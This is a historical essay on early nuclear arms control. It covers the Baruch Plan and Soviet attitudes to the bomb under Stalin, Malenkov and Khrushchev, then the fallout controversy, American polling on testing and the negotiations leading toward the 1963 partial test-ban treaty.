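Historians have given very different answers. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) for the view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They also cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's 2008 book on the bomb and the Cold War for the point that some Americans expected the talks to fail and hoped to blame Moscow. Gregg Herken shows in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that Baruch made the plan more hawkish and gave up quickly when he did not get his way.

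Barton Bernstein's 1974 article *The Quest for Security* puts more weight on caution, and finds that neither government would take the risks that the other's terms required. Larry Gerber argued in 1982 that the plan was part of a larger American effort to build a world order on American principles. The plan's American backers could still have been sincere, because people can honestly believe that an arrangement that suits them is good for everyone.

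The disagreement is partly about whose motives to count. The consultants almost certainly meant what they wrote, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they thought their plan could work. Byrnes started the project to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Truman was interested at first, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not change Soviet behaviour, and his administration continued the talks mainly for their propaganda value.

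Baruch is the hardest to judge. He did very little to find out what Moscow might accept, and he preferred no agreement to a weaker one. However, he had argued to Byrnes in private for the abolition of all weapons, and he had insisted on penalties in closed meetings. If he had only wanted a Soviet refusal, he would have had no need to make these arguments in private. This suggests that he would have welcomed an agreement on his own terms but was comfortable without one, since he expected the United States to stay ahead for years.

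Truman's private letter to Baruch in July 1946 also supports the cautious reading. Truman wrote that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. He was setting a condition for giving up the bomb, though it would have been very hard to meet.

American sincerity is better judged by what Washington would have done if Moscow had accepted the plan, and the evidence on that is less favorable. American forces had shrunk to about three million by June 1946 and kept shrinking. According to Bechhoefer, officials had established by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance "would leave the United States naked". Washington would probably have slowed the stages or added conditions, such as the cuts in the Soviet army that Hickerson had in mind.

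The offer therefore falls short of a restraint that involved real sacrifice, because the United States would have given up its bombs only in the last stages, which it never came close to reaching. Baruch described the bomb as a danger to everyone, and there is no good reason to think he was lying. But whenever fear of the bomb and fear of the Soviet Union called for different terms, he and Truman chose the terms that protected the United States from the Soviet Union. Only the consultants, who were no longer in charge, had sometimes chosen terms that addressed the danger of the bomb instead.

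### Could any plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, in that removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it. Even with better staging and a solution to the problem of inspection, Stalin was by most accounts set on having his own bomb. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely, without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. A more accommodating Soviet leader would still have faced a Congress that wanted to protect the atomic secret, especially after the spy scare.

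Wu is more critical of how the Americans negotiated. They focused on designing a system that would work and gave little thought to whether the Soviets could accept it. They treated the technical requirements as settled facts, then blamed Moscow for ignoring them. They also counted on a long atomic monopoly, which made it seem safe to insist on every point. Had they made fewer of these mistakes, Moscow would have found it harder to refuse without looking unreasonable. But Wu doubts that normal diplomacy could have produced the necessary concessions from either side.

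The case that failure was overdetermined is strongest for the kind of agreement under negotiation, with a world authority, free access for inspectors and no national bombs. It is less certain for smaller agreements, which the Commission never seriously explored. Stimson's proposal that the three governments stop making bombs would have demanded much less at the start. Still, any agreement had to deal with one side having the bomb and the other not. If it stopped the Soviet project, Stalin would probably have refused it or cheated. If it let the project continue, Congress would have had to approve the end of the American monopoly, and in 1946 most Americans still wanted to keep the secret.

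## How Soviet leaders saw the bomb and the United States

Any remedy for the danger of the bomb needed Moscow's consent, so it matters whether Soviet leaders ever saw the bomb itself as the danger. For decades Western historians had little evidence about this. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that before the late 1980s he had only official statements, some very opaque military writing and what the American government said about Soviet forces. The archives opened since then document fairly well what Soviet leaders ordered and, after 1953, what they told one another. Historians still have to infer Stalin's own reasoning mostly from his public statements, the memories of people who met him and the pattern of his decisions.

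### Stalin and the American monopoly

Despite his spies' reports, Stalin did not grasp what the American project would mean until the United States used the bomb. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had even reported the planned date of the first test, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of Holloway's book. After Nagasaki, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, to ask for whatever he liked. On 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief.

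According to Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Stalin saw Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand in the peace settlement. He feared they would use the bomb to pressure him. He responded with a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", which in practice meant refusing concessions so as not to look frightened. The Americans first encountered this policy in London in September 1945, when they had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with.

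A year later Stalin gave written answers to a British journalist, Alexander Werth, which the American embassy translated in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* (1946). He wrote that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war. He acknowledged that the American monopoly created a threat, but said that it would not last and that use of the bomb would be banned. Stalin had no bomb, so he had a reason to play it down, and the embassy told the State Department (1946) that his conciliatory tone seemed to be only a "limited tactical move". But he was not simply bluffing about the bomb's military value. An American military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and Holloway reads the fragmentary evidence as suggesting that Soviet planners thought much the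 same in 1950.

In November 1949, ten weeks after the first Soviet test, Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's deputies, more or less said that a bomb in Soviet hands alone would not have worried him. The newspaper report *Russia Does Not Want War, Is Sure Of Her Might, Says Deputy-Premier* quotes him as saying that atomic energy produced "death-dealing weapons" in imperialist hands but would bring technical progress in Soviet hands.

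In an interview with the party newspaper Pravda, *Prohibition of Atomic Weapons* (Stalin 1951), Stalin argued that peace required first ending the American monopoly on the bomb and then banning it, because the Americans would agree to a ban only when they saw that they were no longer alone in having it. On this reasoning, the Soviet bomb was a step towards disarmament. Truman had justified the hydrogen bomb in a similar way.

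However, Vuori quotes a biography in which Stalin says privately that atomic weapons "can hardly be used without spelling the end of the world". If he did say this, he understood the view that the bomb itself was the threat but did not base his policy on it. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, a study of Khrushchev and nuclear war, point out that the Kremlin kept planning for a nuclear third world war after 1949. Shortly before his death, Stalin wrote that war would remain inevitable until imperialism was destroyed.

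### What Stalin stood to lose from inspection

In 1946 Stalin had a secret bomb project to protect. Prisoners and soldiers were building a plutonium plant in the Urals. On 25 December, days before the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the American proposals, Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow. Inspectors with free access could have found the plants, and the United States would then have known where to bomb and how long it had before the Soviet Union built its own weapon.

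The claim that these risks decided the matter for Stalin is an inference, because the 1946 cables from his files, which the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes, deal with wording and tactics. The cables do show that he was willing to make concessions in public. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

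He risked little by this, because the inspection bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He was also trying to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, which required a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan whether or not he expected anyone to accept it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. Gromyko was well placed to know, but he was giving his own judgement in old age, not reporting anything Stalin had said.

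By 1951 Stalin was calling the American version of control "a mockery of control". He claimed that it would let countries keep making bombs in proportion to their raw materials, and so make the bomb legal. This was misleading, since the quotas in the Western plan were for atomic fuel and plants, and no country would have kept bombs once the plan was fully in effect. His claim was more justified if he meant the years before then, when the United States could have continued making bombs.

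### The Stockholm Appeal

From 16 to 19 March 1950, a Soviet-backed peace organization led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist with a Nobel Prize in chemistry, met in Stockholm and launched a petition against the bomb. The petition, known as the Stockholm Appeal, was a few sentences long. It demanded an absolute ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control, and declared that the first government to use them would commit a crime against humanity. The organizers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of nearly all Soviet adults. Bunk's *When W. E. B. Du Bois was Un-American* lists Marc Chagall, Thomas Mann and Pablo Picasso among the signers.

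The Appeal described only the bomb as the threat, but it did not affect the two powers equally. The United States relied on being able to use atomic bombs first if the Soviet army attacked Western Europe. The Soviet Union had very few bombs, could have managed without using them first, and was building more while its citizens signed. None of this made the Appeal's claims about the bomb false, and many people outside the Soviet bloc no doubt signed because they agreed with them.

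The main organization behind the Appeal in the United States was the Peace Information Center in New York, chaired by W. E. B. Du Bois, the 82-year-old historian and civil rights leader. FARA.us' account of the case, *A Look Back*, describes Du Bois and the other officers as people who believed that nuclear weapons would lead to the destruction of humanity. The Center opened in April 1950 and closed in October under government pressure, but a grand jury still indicted it and five of its officers on 9 February 1951. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Peace Information Center*, the Center was charged with failing to register as the agent of a foreign principal, and its officers with failing to make it register.

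The trial took place in November. The government's star witness, former Assistant Attorney General O. John Rogge, admitted that he had invited Du Bois to work with the international peace movement himself. Judge McGuire acquitted the defendants as soon as the prosecution had finished. According to the National Guardian (1951), a left-wing weekly that sympathized with Du Bois, the judge said that sending the case to a jury would let it "speculate on a speculation".

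Soviet sponsorship made the weapon framing dangerous to promote in the United States, and is commonly said to have discredited it. The Korean War began while the Center was still collecting signatures, and a Soviet-backed peace petition became very hard to defend. The House Un-American Activities Committee gave both the Center and Du Bois their own sections in its report *Communist "Peace" Offensive*. The Center stayed closed after Du Bois was acquitted, and the State Department later refused him a passport for years.

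But the Appeal came too late to explain why the weapon framing was weak. By the time of the Stockholm meeting, the talks on international control had failed and Truman had approved the hydrogen bomb. At most, the Appeal made it harder for that framing to recover.

There is also some evidence that the Soviet campaign worked. Holloway quotes John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who complained in February 1953 of "Soviet success to date in setting atomic weapons apart from all other weapons". Eisenhower wanted to consider using them in Korea, and in March he and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on doing so. Dulles probably gave Moscow too much credit. Clement Attlee had flown to Washington for reassurance after Truman seemed to suggest in November 1950 that he might use the bomb in Korea, and Attlee's worry did not depend on a Soviet petition.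 Soviet sponsorship seems to have badly hurt the people and organizations connected with the Appeal, but its effect on what Americans thought about the bomb is much harder to see.

### Malenkov and the physicists

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors soon began to read about the hydrogen bomb. That spring the American magazine Look published "How Hellish is the H-bomb?", which claimed that radiation from a bomb dropped in the middle of the Pacific could drift to the United States and kill millions. Craig and Radchenko found that Soviet officials classified the article as top secret and sent it to only 23 leaders. Malenkov, now prime minister, was first on the list. In July he ordered a study of how to protect the population in a nuclear war, and in August he received a report on the destruction caused by a new Soviet bomb.

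On 12 March 1954 Malenkov told an election meeting that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". TIME's *The Cold War* pointed out that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had taught them for years that a war would destroy only capitalism. Molotov, for example, had promised in 1950 that a new war would "sweep away imperialism", as TIME's *Russia* reported. Malenkov spoke eleven days after the American test at Bikini, but the archives suggest that he had been worried since before the test. Churchill had similar thoughts, and three days before the speech he wrote to Eisenhower that four or five hydrogen bombs would kill several million people in London.

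In March, Kurchatov and several other Soviet physicists drafted an article in reply to Eisenhower's proposal for sharing atomic material. They warned that there was practically no protection against atomic weapons and that using them on a large scale would annihilate the warring states. According to Holloway's book, they also estimated that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable. This was probably a large exaggeration, though it came from the people who built the Soviet bombs. The article reached Khrushchev, the head of the party, on 1 April, but the Soviet press did not publish it.

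The article is in the archives, but the evidence for Khrushchev's reaction is weaker because it comes from a book by his son Sergei. According to Sergei, his father was surprised and telephoned Kurchatov, who told him that the article understated the danger.

Malenkov soon retreated. On 26 April 1954 he returned to the old doctrine, telling the Supreme Soviet that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would lead to the collapse of capitalism. His colleagues still criticized the March speech at a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken the speech for official policy, and Molotov called it "a very dangerous theoretical error". Molotov added that Joliot-Curie had written the same "gibberish" about the destruction of humankind, and that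 the party had printed it only to avoid embarrassing him. Joliot-Curie, who had launched the Stockholm Appeal, evidently believed what it said about the bomb more firmly than his sponsors did.

The Central Committee's decree, which Khrushchev read out at the meeting (Wilson Center, *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group*, 1955), also objected on practical grounds that people who thought a war would end civilization might give up resisting the imperialists, who were counting on "atomic blackmail". Vuori writes that Malenkov lost his post for defeatism, but the transcripts suggest a more ordinary power struggle. The decree also blamed him for his closeness to Beria, his views on Germany, his promises of consumer goods and the poor state of Soviet farming. Khrushchev probably cared more about removing a rival than about Malenkov's argument that war would end civilization, since he was making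 the same argument himself within a year.

### Khrushchev's doctrine of 1956

Drafts in the Soviet archives show that the change came between July and December 1955. In July, before the Geneva summit with the Western powers, the leadership rejected a Foreign Ministry passage saying that a nuclear war would devastate the Soviet Union too. In December, it debated a proposed treaty with the United States and left in a passage saying that the new weapons put the people of all countries in similar danger.

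In between, Eisenhower had told the Soviet leaders over dinner at Geneva that a country which used modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Then, on 22 November, the Soviet Union had tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, after reducing the bomb's power for fear of doing too much damage. Craig and Radchenko emphasize the test, while Holloway puts more weight on what the leaders learned about one another. He argues that by the mid-1950s each leader knew that nuclear war was unacceptable, that the others knew this too, and that they knew he knew it. That made it easier for each side to rely on the other's caution without either giving up a bomb. Khrushchev remembered coming home encouraged that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them.

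On 14 February 1956 Khrushchev told the Twentieth Party Congress that war was "not fatalistically inevitable" (Khrushchov 1961). Lenin had taught that imperialism made wars inevitable, and Khrushchev said this had been correct when imperialism covered the world and its opponents were weak. He argued that a strong socialist camp, a large group of other countries working against war, and a bigger labour and peace movement could now stop the imperialists from starting one. He also said that the only alternative to coexistence was "the most destructive war in history", but his formal argument rested on Soviet strength. This let him drop Stalin's conclusion without admitting that Malenkov had been right. Craig and Radchenko quote a stronger line from the speech, that both blocs had weapons which made war unthinkable, but it comes from a French diplomatic dispatch written more than three weeks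 later.

Khrushchev feared the bomb, and he also used the fear of it to threaten other countries. On 13 January 1956 he and Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet head of state, received a group of Iranian parliamentarians. Voroshilov said that with such weapons "we'll all die in a few generations". In the same conversation Khrushchev asked whether the Iranians, whose country had joined a Western alliance, would find it interesting "to catch several hydrogen bombs". That November he threatened Britain and France over their invasion of Egypt, and he always believed, wrongly, that his threats had made them withdraw.

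Craig and Radchenko argue that, despite his threats, Khrushchev was convinced that a nuclear war must never happen. He retreated from most of his crises. But when he demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave Berlin, he put the chance of a general war at about 5%. If such a war would have killed 200 million people, that risk amounted to 10 million expected deaths, four times the 2.5 million West Berliners for whom he thought the Americans would not fight. A leader who considered the bomb a greater danger than his rival would not have taken that risk over a city. Like Eisenhower, Khrushchev feared nuclear war but also found nuclear weapons very useful. In January 1960 he announced a cut of more than a million men in the Soviet armed forces, arguing that missiles and hydrogen bombs could protect the country more cheaply.

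### The Chinese objection

The Chinese communists thought the new doctrine conceded too much. In 1946 Mao Zedong had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" that Americans used to scare people, and said that people, not one or two new weapons, decided wars. Stalin made nearly the same point within weeks, in his answers to Werth. Neither leader had a bomb yet, and both had good reason to discourage fear of it.

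Mao kept to this view after Moscow had abandoned it. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he said that even if half of mankind died in an atomic war, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev considered this naive and dangerous. Some smaller communist parties also objected, because a country the size of Czechoslovakia could not expect half its people to survive.

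Mao's arithmetic was appalling, but the Chinese position had a serious argument behind it. If imperialism still caused wars, telling people that any war might end civilization would help whichever side was more willing to threaten one. The Central Committee had said much the same about Malenkov in 1955. A weaker country that showed its fear of the bomb would also be easier to bully, as Stalin had thought in 1945. The argument fails if both sides act on it, because two governments that each refuse to look frightened can easily end up in a war that neither wants.

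Khrushchev saw this risk in August 1958, when China began shelling islands held by Taiwan without consulting him. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese prime minister, told Gromyko that if the Americans bombed China, the Chinese did not expect the Soviet Union to get involved. Khrushchev replied that any doubt about the alliance would be very dangerous, and publicly promised nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on China. But the crisis showed him that Mao could drag him into a war. In 1959 he went back on a promise to give China a prototype atomic bomb, and in 1960 he withdrew about 1,400 Soviet experts.

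## Fallout and the test ban: harm without a war

In the early 1950s, Soviet and American leaders who feared the bomb feared a war with each other. Anyone who saw the other side as the real threat could therefore reply that the bomb was dangerous only because of that enemy. Radioactive fallout from weapons tests made this argument harder to make. After 1954, Americans learned that their own government's tests were putting radioactive material into their food and their children's bones, though the Soviet Union had done nothing to them. They could still defend the tests as necessary for protection, but they now had to say how much harm the tests did and who should bear it.

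### Candour and Atoms for Peace

The first proposal for a test ban came before the fallout scare. In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency among the others. That year Bush urged the government to postpone the first full-scale hydrogen test and ask Moscow to agree that neither country would hold one. This revived Fermi and Rabi's idea of a ban that instruments abroad could check. According to Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a study of American opinion and arms control, Truman briefly considered the proposal but went ahead with the test because the weather would have turned any postponement into a six-month delay.

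The Oppenheimer panel's report reached the new Eisenhower administration in early 1953. The panel recommended telling the public how fast both arsenals were growing, since people could not judge a policy whose main facts were secret. Oppenheimer (1953) published part of the argument that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life, and doubted that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. But he also thought friendly offers to a hostile and secretive government had failed, and he wanted better air defences.

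Eisenhower liked the idea of candour, and his aides began drafting speeches under the name Operation Candor. The drafts described atomic war so vividly that the staff called them the "Bang! Bang!" papers, and Eisenhower worried that they would frighten people without offering any hope. That December, in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations, he supplied the hope by offering bomb material for peaceful use. He also told the delegates that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed forces. The offer led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it did not slow the production of bombs.

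### The Bravo test

In February 1954 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked Eisenhower to invite UN observers to the next Pacific tests and to offer Moscow a pause in testing. Eisenhower refused both. The first of those tests, Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, or 6 megatons, and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the bomb's lithium fuel, part of which contributed far more to the explosion than they had expected.

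The explosion tore up a coral reef and scattered it downwind as radioactive powder. Within about five hours the powder was falling on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, where people took it for snow and some ate it. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but did not start until two days later. The world heard about the test because of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which returned to port on 14 March with all 23 of its crew contaminated. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep enemies from gathering information rather than to protect health.

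American officials first looked for communist ties among the fishermen. The embassy in Tokyo asked whether they belonged to political parties, listened to communist radio stations or had communist relatives. The Japanese Foreign Ministry found no such connections. In April, the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. Washington called their suggestions reasonable, but answered that the tests served "general peace and security".

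The Japanese government tried to reassure shoppers by checking tuna against very strict limits. *Political Fallout*, Higuchi's history of the fallout controversy, describes how this backfired because inspectors kept finding contaminated fish. A petition against hydrogen bombs, led by housewives, had gathered more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955. Unlike the Stockholm Appeal, this campaign did not begin with a Soviet-backed organization, so it was harder to dismiss.

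On 2 April 1954, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. That month the Joint Chiefs rejected the idea because they thought the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that Moscow would use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. After a review in June, Eisenhower kept the policy of refusing a standstill.

### From the soil to the bone

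A nuclear explosion produces a mixture of radioactive atoms. When the fireball touches the ground, many of them stick to debris and fall within hours, as they did at Rongelap. A large explosion also throws fine radioactive particles into the upper atmosphere, where they spread around the world and fall over months or years, mostly in rain.

Strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, worried people most because its chemistry resembles that of calcium. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, explained how it gets into the body. Plants take up strontium-90 from the soil along with calcium, cows eat the plants, and people drink the milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. The body then builds it into bones and teeth, where it irradiates the bone and marrow and can cause bone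 cancer and leukaemia. Children absorb more of it than adults because their skeletons are growing.

Scientists on both sides accepted most of this but disagreed about whether very small doses did any harm. The Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that fallout gave most Americans much less radiation than they got from rocks and cosmic rays. Edward Teller, the most prominent defender of testing, and his colleague Albert Latter compared the danger to that of being an ounce overweight.

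An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that fallout gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Nobody would change their life over such a risk. But among the 3 billion people then alive it would mean

3,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30,000 deaths.

If doses below some threshold are harmless, as many defenders of testing thought possible, the number of deaths might be zero. Counting cases could not settle the matter, because 30,000 extra cancers could not be detected among the many millions that occur anyway. Radiation protection agencies now generally assume there is no threshold, which is closer to the critics' view.

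The critics, too, paid much less attention to iodine-131 than to strontium-90 in the 1950s. Iodine-131 reaches people through fresh milk and collects in the thyroid. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests alone would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans, though most would not be fatal.

In June 1956, expert committees in the United States and Britain published reports on radiation. Both reports were fairly reassuring about genetic damage, but Higuchi notes that the committees strongly disagreed about the risk of cancer from strontium-90. Advocates of a test ban could now argue that governments should stop testing until they knew more. Their opponents replied with the "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb that would produce very little fallout. In June 1957, Eisenhower was inclined to accept a Soviet offer to pause testing for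 two or three years, but scientists working for the commission convinced him that they needed more tests to develop a clean bomb.

The St. Louis group began its own measurements in December 1958 by asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Volunteers eventually collected about 320,000. The group's laboratory opened in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the group found about fifty times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in St. Louis in 1963 as in those of children born there in 1950.

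The survey behind this famous figure measured exposure and did not check whether the children later became ill, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out. The figure also cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty, because children born that year did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a St. Louis physician, did present results from the survey to the Senate in 1963, but they came from children born earlier.

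### The campaign against testing

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented in London on 9 July 1955, was the purest statement of the weapon framing in these years. Einstein had signed it a week before his death that April. It mentioned the Japanese fishermen and warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves as members of a biological species. This was a change for Russell, who in the late 1940s had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. One of the eleven signers was Joliot-Curie, who had launched the Stockholm Appeal.

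The manifesto said that banning the bomb would not be enough, because governments at war would start making bombs again whatever they had promised in peacetime. Nitze's group had made the same point in NSC 68 and concluded that the United States needed more weapons, while Russell and Einstein concluded that governments had to give up war.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, asked for much less. His petition of May 1957 called for an international agreement to stop testing, as a first step toward disarmament. By January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries had signed it. In a televised debate with Pauling that February, Teller argued that the danger from fallout was tiny or nonexistent, that tests would make weapons cleaner and more useful for defence, and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban. The last two arguments did not depend on the science of fallout,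 so Pauling could not answer them with better data.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, brought the campaign to people who were not scientists. It introduced itself in November 1957 with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, and within a year it had about 25,000 members. In 1962 it published a picture of Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known paediatrician, looking down at a small girl, and told readers in the caption that he was worried. Readers didn't need a theory of international relations to understand why, because the threat was fallout in the milk that American children drank.

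Campaigners still faced suspicions about their loyalty. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) called peacetime nuclear explosions a substantial threat to people's well-being. Harold Shapiro wrote it under the pseudonym "Jules Laurents" because he feared the hunt for communists then under way. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped collect his signatures, and he refused. The same year Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE of letting in communists, and its leaders responded by barring them, which drove out some of its supporters. The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that such pressure pushed scientists to limit themselves to technical rather than moral objections.

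### What the polls measured

Graham examined 42 national polls and 18 state polls and found that, between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60% of respondents supported continued American testing and an average of 67% supported a ban that included the Soviet Union. Many Americans must have held both views. This differs from the usual account, in which fear of fallout turned the American public against testing and forced the government to act.

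The table combines his figures with those in the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*. The questions are shortened.

| Date and pollster | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954, Gallup | Should the United States go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes | Graham |
| 1955 and 1956, National Opinion Research Center | Should the United States stop its hydrogen bomb tests? | 15% yes, 80% no | Graham |
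| Same polls | Should all countries, including Russia, agree to stop? | About 65% in favour, counting the 15% above | Graham |
| April 1957, Gallup | If all other nations agree to stop, should the United States? | 64% yes, 28% no | Coalition |
| April 1958, Gallup | Should the United States stop? | 28% yes, 60% no | Coalition |
| September 1961, Minnesota Poll | Was the United States right to resume testing? | 89% yes | Graham |
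| August 1963, Gallup | Should the Senate approve the partial ban? | 61% yes, 18% no | Coalition |
| October 1966, Harris | Was signing the treaty a good idea? | 75% good, 8% bad | Coalition |

In 1957, 64% supported a test ban when Gallup asked about an agreement that bound everyone. In 1958 Gallup asked instead about the United States stopping alone, and support was 28%. The coalition's own graph shows these two results as a fall in support for a ban.

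Adlai Stevenson missed this distinction when he ran against Eisenhower in 1956. He proposed an end to large hydrogen bomb tests and let voters think the United States might stop by itself. Eisenhower attacked him for that and won easily. Graham considers Stevenson's approach a serious mistake, because most voters would have supported the same proposal if it had included the Soviet Union.

The share of Americans who could explain fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, and by 1957 about half the public called it a danger. But 61% still thought in 1961 that the air did not yet contain enough radiation to be harmful. In most polls, only 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a treaty. The treaty did not make Americans trust Moscow. In November 1963, after it had come into force, 73% told the Harris poll that Soviet agreement did not mean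 Russia had become more peaceful.

This is strong evidence against the idea that most Americans came to see the bomb as a greater threat than the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence about why leaders acted. A president may care about allies, neutral countries and his own conscience as well as polls. Higuchi finds that some leaders and scientific advisers thought fallout was morally wrong and that this view affected policy up to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives most of the credit to protest around the world. Graham also cites two studies which found that foreign rather than American opinion persuaded the State Department to support a pause in testing.

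### Geneva and the moratorium

Benjamin Greene argues in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) that Eisenhower had been interested in a ban since 1954 but heard mostly from scientists who opposed one. That changed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and Eisenhower brought a new committee of science advisers into the White House. The committee told him that instruments could detect underground tests from the shock waves they send through the earth. Eisenhower then proposed technical talks without first consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission.

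Experts from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could detect tests down to about 5,000 tons of TNT, with inspectors visiting the site when the readings were unclear. This was the first time the two countries had agreed on how to verify a nuclear agreement. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Both countries hurried to finish their tests, and after two more Soviet explosions in early November, neither tested for almost three years.

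The agreement on verification soon broke down. The experts had based their estimates for underground explosions on a single American test. New tests that October showed that such explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and Latter worked out that a country could muffle one by setting it off in a very large cavern. Teller's side had good technical points, though digging the cavern would have been a huge undertaking. Washington wanted more inspections to make up for the weaker instruments, and Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for spying. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory, which confirmed Soviet suspicions and ended the last serious talks of Eisenhower's presidency.

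The moratorium was not a treaty, so either side could end it at will. In the summer of 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev decided to resume testing. Andrei Sakharov objected. He had calculated in 1958 that every megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill thousands of people, and he thought the new tests would add little to Soviet security. Khrushchev told him in front of the other leaders to leave politics to politicians. The Soviet Union carried out about fifty tests in the air in sixty days, including one of 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion in history.

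Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The choice bothered him. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, remembered telling him on a wet day that rain brings fallout down. Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether it was in the rain outside. But when the fear of fallout conflicted with the fear of falling behind the Soviet Union, he chose to test.

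### Cuba and the Moscow treaty

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over the island, and the commander of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships reportedly considered using a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

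Both men had now seen how events could escape their control, and they mentioned a test ban in their letters within days. Graham finds little sign that the crisis changed American public opinion on a ban. The crisis mainly affected the two men making the decisions.

Washington and Moscow still disagreed about inspection. By early 1963 Washington had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered three. A private count of Senate votes showed that a complete ban would fall about ten short of the required two-thirds. The obvious solution was to exempt underground tests. Instruments outside a country could detect most tests in the air, so a limited treaty would need no inspectors.

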